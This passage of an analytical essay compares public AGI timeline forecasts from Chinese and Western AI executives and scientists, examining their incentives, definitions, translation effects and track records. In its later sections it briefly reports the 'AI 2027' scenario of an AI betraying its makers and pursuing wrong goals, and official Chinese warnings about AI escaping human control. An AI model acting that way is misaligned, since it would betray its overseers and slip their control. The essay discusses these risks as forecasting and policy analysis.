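LeCun is the most pessimistic of the three, though he gives no date for AGI. Even if his approach were proven right by 2031, it would still have to be built. His closest Chinese counterpart is Dai Qionghai, who says that people haven't found the right road to AGI. Even LeCun isn't purely an academic, since he founded an AI company after leaving Meta, and its approach depends on today's language models being insufficient.

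The optimists match less closely. Huang Tiejun says AGI exists to a certain extent, while Hinton's forecast is for superintelligence. His date is at least thirteen years earlier than the 2049 date in the Chinese roadmap, but the roadmap came out nine months before he spoke, and 2049 is also the centenary of the People's Republic. This group is too small to suggest that Chinese academics as a whole expect AGI later. In the international surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia actually gave earlier dates.

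Company heads' forecasts differ by country. Brockman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all give or imply a year before 2030 for AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in September that he thought AGI was already here, but added that there was no chance of thousands of agents founding another Nvidia by themselves. None of the Chinese company heads has made a similar claim that is still current.

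Comparing leaders by job title can also mislead. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, and people who start such companies are likely to think it achievable fairly soon. Li founded a search engine in 2000 and came to AI later, so his nearest Western counterpart may be Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet. Liang is a better match for Hassabis but has given no date for AGI.

### How much of the gap remains?

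The clearest gap between company heads was in 2024, when Li's and Musk's forecasts differed by more than seven years. Li has since withdrawn his estimate, so nobody can update that figure.

Zhang Peng's doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030 is the only statement from a Chinese company head that still narrows down the date. If he still holds that view, he expects AGI at least two years later than Amodei does and at least slightly later than Hassabis does. The gap could be much larger, because he gave no latest date. However, he spoke before the models of 2026 existed, so he may now expect AGI as early as they do.

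It is easier to show that Western company heads are more willing to give dates. They regularly name a year or a short range. Liang, Tang, Yang Zhilin and Yan Junjie all run companies that aim for AGI, but none of them has a current public forecast with a date. The lack of a date doesn't show whether they privately expect AGI soon or decades from now.

Distance from the most advanced research is the best-supported explanation for this difference, although it doesn't explain every case. Fundraising is a popular explanation, but it fits China surprisingly poorly.

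### Distance from the frontier

Leaders of the top laboratories see models months before anyone else, and they would also be the first to see if AI were accelerating their own research. Outsiders have often expected progress to be slower than it was. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022, published researchers thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

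Some people in China gave short forecasts, or shortened their earlier ones, after working with better models. Luo gave hers after watching agents multiply her team's output, and Wang Xingxing brought forward his date for robots after his company tested GPT-6. Similarly, the AI Futures Project moved its dates largely because of what seemed to be happening inside one laboratory.

But Chinese companies' lag is too small to explain a seven-year gap in forecasts by itself. They can study the leading public models, and their own best models are only months behind. A six-month lag alone would justify a forecast only six months later. The lag could explain the gap only if seeing the acceleration first-hand changes how fast people expect progress to continue.

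Western leaders' forecasts don't consistently match how well their laboratories are doing either. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Google's next flagship model was months late and the company had lost senior researchers to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis does give the latest date of the Western leaders. But in the TIME interview that 爱范儿 summarises, Altman admitted that OpenAI had also fallen behind, both on its products and on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. A week after that article appeared, OpenAI's Brockman made the boldest statement of anyone.

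ChinaTalk suggests a related motive, that a company behind in a race has reason to hope the race is far from over. That fits Liang, who assumes America will keep its lead for now and doesn't sound hurried. It would also give a trailing company in any country a reason to expect a late date, and Brockman is again the counterexample.

### Scarce computing power

Chinese companies have far fewer chips than American ones, and a founder without enough chips for a very large training run may find it hard to imagine AGI arriving soon. Even Hassabis, who has access to Google's data centres, said in April that computing power was the biggest bottleneck.

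However, those with late forecasts gave other reasons. Li said that nobody knew how to reach human-level intelligence, Chen cited continual learning, and Zhang said the concept was too vague to put a date on. More chips would not directly resolve any of these objections, although they would let researchers test more ideas.

A chip shortage in China also does little to delay AGI elsewhere. Li was answering people who said AGI was two or five years away, and they clearly meant AGI anywhere in the world, so Baidu's chip supply should have had little effect on his forecast.

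The chip shortage works somewhat better as an explanation for silence. A company that can't be sure how many chips it will have next year can't easily promise a result in three years. Altman can set March 2028 as the goal for an automated researcher partly because he can plan the data centres it will need.

### Fundraising

Western lab leaders have plenty to gain from forecasting early dates for AGI. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026 and OpenAI's was about $40 billion, according to 爱范儿. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November. In the headline of its article on OpenAI's end-of-year date, 钛媒体 links the date to a contest for capital. Siegler thinks AGI has become just a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

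Hassabis has investors too. Alphabet can pay for DeepMind out of its profits, but he also runs Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

It is hard to attribute the difference in forecasts to fundraising, because Chinese founders were raising money too. Zhipu filed plans to list its shares in April 2025, and five months later Zhang gave reporters his cautious forecast for 2030. Liang was asking investors for billions when he declined to say when AGI would come.

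Investors in the two countries may reward different promises. Li's contrast between American models and Chinese applications would give a Chinese company a reason to talk about customers instead of AGI. That could explain Zhang's position, but not Liang's, because Liang told his investors that nearly all of DeepSeek's resources would go into research and still raised the money. Fundraising is therefore a much better explanation for why an American company might announce an "AGI era" than for why a Chinese company wouldn't.

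### Definitions

Zhang and Altman appeared to disagree in 2025 mostly because they meant different things by AGI. Different definitions also explain some of the gap between Brockman, who calls AGI fuzzy and says it is here, and Li, who by late 2025 was describing one model that is better than everyone at everything.

In other cases, adjusting for differences in definition widens the gap. A more demanding definition should lead to a later date, but Amodei and Hassabis use very demanding definitions and still give early dates. In 2024, Li used a much less demanding definition than Amodei's and gave a much later date. Amodei would presumably have given an even earlier year if he had used Li's definition.

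Tang and Hassabis are the best pair to compare, because both have used Einstein's work as a measure of AGI. Tang wrote in his July letter that AGI should be able to produce original knowledge on the level of relativity, but he has not said when he expects it. Three months after the letter, Hassabis, who has proposed much the same standard, expected AGI within two to three years. Their definitions therefore can't explain why only Hassabis has given a date.

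### What it is prudent to say

OpenAI's leaders had the clearest practical reason to be careful with the word AGI, because the company's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to achieving it. Those consequences had gone by the time Brockman spoke in September 2026, as he pointed out, so he could welcome everyone to the AGI era with much less risk of a dispute with OpenAI's largest partner. This doesn't prove that the contract had kept OpenAI quiet before.

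An early date can also serve as a warning. Altman told his interviewers that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which is more urgent if the singularity is near. This explanation fits Hassabis less well. He warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards improve, but he opposes writing rules before people understand the technology, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The two leaders give similarly early dates despite having quite different views on regulation.

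In the leaked transcript, Liang spoke freely to investors about chips, money and rivals, but he gave no year for AGI even though he was asked about timing more than once. This suggests that his failure to give a date is not just caution in public. He may still have reason to be cautious, since a prominent founder in China may prefer not to attract attention. ChinaTalk describes him as taking pains to control how people in China talk about DeepSeek, and as discouraging praise of individual researchers.

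Chinese company heads' reluctance to name a year isn't due to a general ban on the subject. Other people in China have given early dates in public without any obvious trouble. Luo did so on a podcast, and Huang Tiejun, who chairs a research institute in Beijing, said AGI had partly arrived. Officials attended the forum where scientists presented a roadmap to superintelligence.

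## How much can these public statements be trusted as forecasts?

Public statements about when AGI will arrive deserve little trust as predictions of the year. Nobody has a track record of predicting it, because AGI can arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as a weak signal, but they rate the general shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models as a strong one.

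Incentives and politics both affect what people in China say, but neither consistently pushes the dates they give for AGI earlier or later, so a reader can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a few years. Some of these speakers did fairly well at predicting what AI would do during 2026.

### Which way do incentives push?

A founder who is raising money has a reason to give an early date for AGI, since investors may pay more for a company that seems close to its goal. But if the date passes without AGI, a listed company will still have to answer to its shareholders. It is safer to suggest that the company is close to AGI without giving a date, which is roughly what Tang Jie and Yan Junjie have done.

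Companies that sell AI agents to businesses want customers to believe that AI will soon do most of their work, but they also need those customers to keep paying for help. A forecast that AI will do most tasks therefore suits them better than a forecast that it will do all of them. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the AI company 01.AI, took part in a public dialogue in early 2026. According to Fudan University's summary, the speakers expected AI that can do 90 percent of human tasks within two to three years, or by 2028 to 2029. They also called 2026 the first year in which companies would deploy teams of agents.

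The summary doesn't separate Lee's views from the other speaker's. If the forecast is Lee's, he comes closer than any other head of a Chinese AI company to giving a current date for AGI. But the last 10 percent could take a long time. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains.

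Some incentives affect what speakers say about how AGI will be reached more than what they say about when. Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026), a record of a panel at Davos in January, quotes Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, as saying that her company had matched leading models with 1 percent of the resources of comparable laboratories. Moonshot benefits if investors think efficiency matters more than chips, whether AGI is five or twenty years away.

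Institute heads want support for their own approach, so they have a reason to say it is close to AGI and a rival's approach is far from it. Song-Chun Zhu and Huang Tiejun each see AGI, or the beginnings of it, in the kind of system their own institute builds.

However, having an incentive doesn't make a forecast wrong. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start a company to build it, so a founder may have held that view before having any incentive to promote it.

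Remarks that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, Tang told the AGI-Next summit that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening", ChinaTalk reports. The moderator asked Lin Junyang of Alibaba how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in three to five years. Lin called the question dangerous, said speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything, and put the chance at 20 percent. Zhang Peng's doubts about 2030 and Liang Wenfeng's refusal to give investors a date also went against their financial interests.

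Agreement between speakers can also be misleading. Sarma and colleagues warn that laboratories and forecasters share social networks and incentives, so they can all make the same mistake. Four researchers who agree at one summit provide less evidence than four who reached the same view separately.

Forecasts can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies planned around it because they expected competitors to keep up, and Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. A prediction that AGI will arrive soon could similarly attract money and staff that bring it closer, which is part of Zhu's complaint about the American narrative.

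### What reaches English-language readers

Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, observed that Chinese media quickly translate what prominent Western figures say about AI, while English-speaking audiences seldom engage with their Chinese counterparts. The observation was about AI governance, but it also applies to forecasts. English-language readers see a Chinese forecast only if someone thinks it is worth translating, which favours surprising forecasts. These need not predict that AGI will arrive soon, because a Chinese founder who dismisses Silicon Valley's excitement is also newsworthy.

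Translation can change a forecast. Three English versions of Lin's remarks at AGI-Next, from ChinaTalk, Geopolitechs and Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), differ in wording that affects his forecast.

| Lin's subject | ChinaTalk | Geopolitechs | Wallstreetcn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that feels human | At least a year away | About a year away | At least a year away |
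| Tasks on a computer | Some could happen quickly this year | May be solved this year | Can be completed quickly this year |
| AI that trains AI | Left out of the shortened text | May become a standard process | May soon be possible |

In the first row, a lower bound becomes a date. In the second, a modest expectation of progress becomes almost a promise. The third row matters most because only one version includes the word "soon". Without that word, Lin made no prediction about timing.

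Summaries can cause larger errors. Wallstreetcn's introduction to a transcript says that several leading figures put China's chance of leading the next paradigm at no more than 20 percent. In the transcript, only Lin gives that figure, and he was answering a question about the leading company. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, asked the same question, said the probability was quite high.

Readers can catch these mistakes when a full transcript exists, as it does for this summit, but usually not when the only source is a paraphrase of a podcast or interview.

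### Targets for adoption, but no date for AGI

The Chinese government's AI Plus plan, launched in August 2025, aims for 70 percent adoption of AI agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030, according to Digital Watch. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told the Davos panel that the plan emphasises adoption and leaves out AGI and chips.

Those adoption targets don't indicate when AGI will arrive. Ninety percent of companies could use agents the way nearly every office uses spreadsheets, with people still doing most of the work. The panel also did not specify how to measure adoption.

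The plan may still affect what founders talk about. Talking about customers and factories fits government policy, and a company gets no obvious benefit from naming a year for AGI. This would better explain why founders give no date than why they give a late one.

Official caution also affects how foreigners read the statements that do appear, and they can take one founder's remark as a clue to a state plan. Geopolitechs describes an "information vacuum" that people abroad fill with speculation, including about a secret Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

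Official discussion of extreme risks became more open in late 2026. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay about a possible "intelligence explosion". The essay warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

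The essay is weak evidence that the Party expects superintelligence soon. It warns about what an intelligence explosion could do, which isn't a forecast of when one will happen. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay may represent the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for AI development to slow down.

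The essay also can't explain the forecasts that founders and scientists made before it appeared. It might make later speakers more cautious, since anyone who says superintelligence is close can now expect questions about safety, but it might just as easily make the subject more respectable. A few weeks after the essay came out, the economist Zhu Jiaming declared that the AGI era had begun, so it hasn't stopped people from making early claims.

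jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but don't yet think the same way about superintelligence. If that is right, a founder could sincerely expect AGI soon without expecting the upheaval that many Western forecasters attach to it.

### Do short timelines circulate freely in China?

The Chinese reaction to "AI 2027" is a partial test of how far these public statements can be trusted. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI surpasses human researchers in 2027 while the United States races a fictional Chinese company called DeepCent. Chinese spies steal an American model, and a Chinese AI betrays its makers. A review of nine Chinese articles, videos, posts and discussions from the first few days after publication shows which parts of the scenario reached readers.

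The scenario's dates circulated easily in China. Its website remained accessible there without special software, and Chinese articles about it appeared within a day. The most prominent ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news platforms. In that article's timeline, AGI arrives in July 2027, and by December people have only months left in control.

The parts about China were much less likely to be kept. The same article's timeline left out everything about the country. An excerpt on the video site Bilibili from an interview with two of the scenario's authors covered forecasts and the intelligence explosion, but stopped before the sections on the race with China and on AI that pursues the wrong goals.

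Smaller outlets wrote more freely. One blogger kept the theft, the race and even Taiwan in a post whose title called the scenario science fiction. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views and included people who took the dates seriously and people who dismissed them.

This is further evidence that early dates aren't a forbidden subject in China, but it has serious limits:

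- Nine items from a few days in April 2025 can't represent Chinese media as a whole, especially after the changes of 2026.
- Most of the items reached very few people. Censors may care mainly about material that could mobilise a crowd, and one of the posts had 24 views.
- Nobody outside knows who made the cuts. A nervous author, an editor or an official could all have produced the same article.
- The scenario was foreign. A Chinese founder who depends on licences and state customers may feel less free than a blogger who summarises Americans.

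### The moving horizon

AI forecasters have long had a reputation for saying that human-level AI is about 20 years away, no matter when they are asked. Zhang Peng of Zhipu recalled an early example, the promises researchers made before 1973.

The best-known evidence comes from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Sarma and colleagues quote their finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

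Just over a third of the 95 predictions fell in the 15-to-25-year window, which is weak evidence for a general law of forecasting. The predictions also span six decades, and many were informal remarks that Armstrong had to convert into single years himself. People who publish a prediction may tend to choose a date near enough to be interesting and far enough away to be safe, while those with no idea stay quiet.

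A forecaster can keep moving the expected date of AGI back without making a mistake. Suppose AGI requires one discovery, and the chance of making it is 3.4 percent every year. The chance of making it within 20 years is then about 50 percent, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. If ten years pass without the discovery and nobody learns anything new about how hard it is, the chance for the next 20 years is still about 50 percent, so an honest forecaster would again say 20 years.

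Zhang Yaqin fits the pattern best among the Chinese forecasters. He has twice given a forecast of 15 to 20 years, though only nine months apart. Chen Deli's forecast of 10 to 20 years overlaps with the window, while Luo Fuli's two years and Zhou Hongyi's one year are far outside it.

Elsewhere, Hassabis and the researchers in the large international surveys aren't repeating the old mistake of always putting AGI the same number of years away. They now expect a shorter wait than they once did, though they may still be wrong.

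### How the January 2026 predictions turned out

Zhou's AGI date is the only one that can be checked so far. But the speakers at AGI-Next also made predictions about the coming year, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to judge most of those predictions.

Lin's prediction that AI may soon train AI did fairly well, assuming he did say "soon". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. By September, OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research and development tasks that would take its staff days.

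In Wallstreetcn's version, Lin also said his colleagues who train models would quickly be replaced. Anthropic's figure doesn't support that yet, since nearly three-quarters of the work still needed people more closely involved. Extending the trend is also risky, because the easiest work to automate probably went first. The share rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, doubling about once a month, and at that pace it would have passed 100 percent by the end of October.

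| Speaker | Prediction in January 2026 | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Guangmi, reporting others' expectations | Agents do one to two weeks of human work | OpenAI's system could do a junior AI researcher's work for a week | Right at the lower end |
| Lin Junyang | AI may soon train AI | AI did 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision | Partly right |
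| Lin Junyang | Tasks on a computer may be solved in 2026 | Tasks that take people days became routine, but most AI research still needed close human involvement | Right about the direction, wrong if he meant "solved" |
| Lin Junyang | Memory that feels human is at least a year away | In May, Liang said nobody had a working method for continual learning | Holding so far |
| Tang Jie | A new paradigm "will definitely emerge" in 2026 | By July, Tang thought the problems were disappearing without one | Probably wrong |
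| Tang Jie | 2026 may be an "explosive year" for AI in science | Isomorphic Labs' system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the hardest cases | Looks right, but he set no threshold |
| Lin Junyang | A 20 percent chance that a Chinese company leads in three to five years | Not due until 2029 to 2031 | Too early |

The prediction about agents came closest to being both specific and right, but it didn't require much insight, because anyone who extended the existing trend would have given much the same answer. Li told the panel that agents could already do one to two days of human work. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. A year of that growth multiplies the length by about 3.3 (2 to the power of 12/7), so one to two days becomes 3.3 to 6.6 days, a range that includes the five-day working week.

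Tang's prediction of a new paradigm was harder, because it depended on a discovery. It's also hard to score, because nobody at the summit settled Yao's question about what would count as proof. Tang could still argue that agents that improve their own infrastructure are the new paradigm.

These results suggest that the speakers knew their field well enough to see where agents were heading. That is a modest reason to trust what they say about 2027, and a much weaker reason to trust anyone's date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be accurate on short-term, well-defined questions and poor on long-term, vague ones. They add that AI researchers know the technology but are not necessarily skilled at forecasting, and nobody has shown which kind of expertise matters more for predicting AGI.

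### What would make a forecast more useful?

A definition of AGI would help most. Liang's example of an employee who needs two months to get to know a company could easily become a good one. A forecaster could name the year when an AI, after two months at a company, will do any office job as well as a new employee after the same time. They would also need to say whether they mean their own company's AI or anyone's.

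A probability would clarify what a speaker means by "could" and allow the forecast to be scored. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Lin's 20 percent will score 0.04 if no Chinese company leads and 0.64 if one does. If Yao's "quite high" meant 70 percent, he would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. A single question can't show who is the better forecaster, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Over 50 questions to which Lin gave 20 percent, about ten of the events should occur if the forecasts are well calibrated.

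AGI will never provide 50 questions on which to score forecasters, so they also need to predict earlier milestones. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the case for long timelines would be undermined if AI could complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is about halfway to the second milestone, if the two measures are comparable. A founder who expects AGI in 2035 could say when they expect each milestone, and readers would learn within a few years whether that timetable was holding.

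Forecasts would also be more useful if they stated their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a timeline would change under different policies or levels of investment. A Chinese founder could give one date assuming plentiful chips and another assuming today's shortage continues. If the two dates were almost the same, the shortage would have little effect on that founder's forecast.

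Finally, forecasters should revise their dates publicly and explain why. Wang Xingxing did this when he shortened his forecast for robots after his company's tests of GPT-6. Others can check that reason and ask him to lengthen the forecast again if the robots disappoint. Robin Li dropped his estimate without replacing it, so nobody can tell how much his view of the date has changed.
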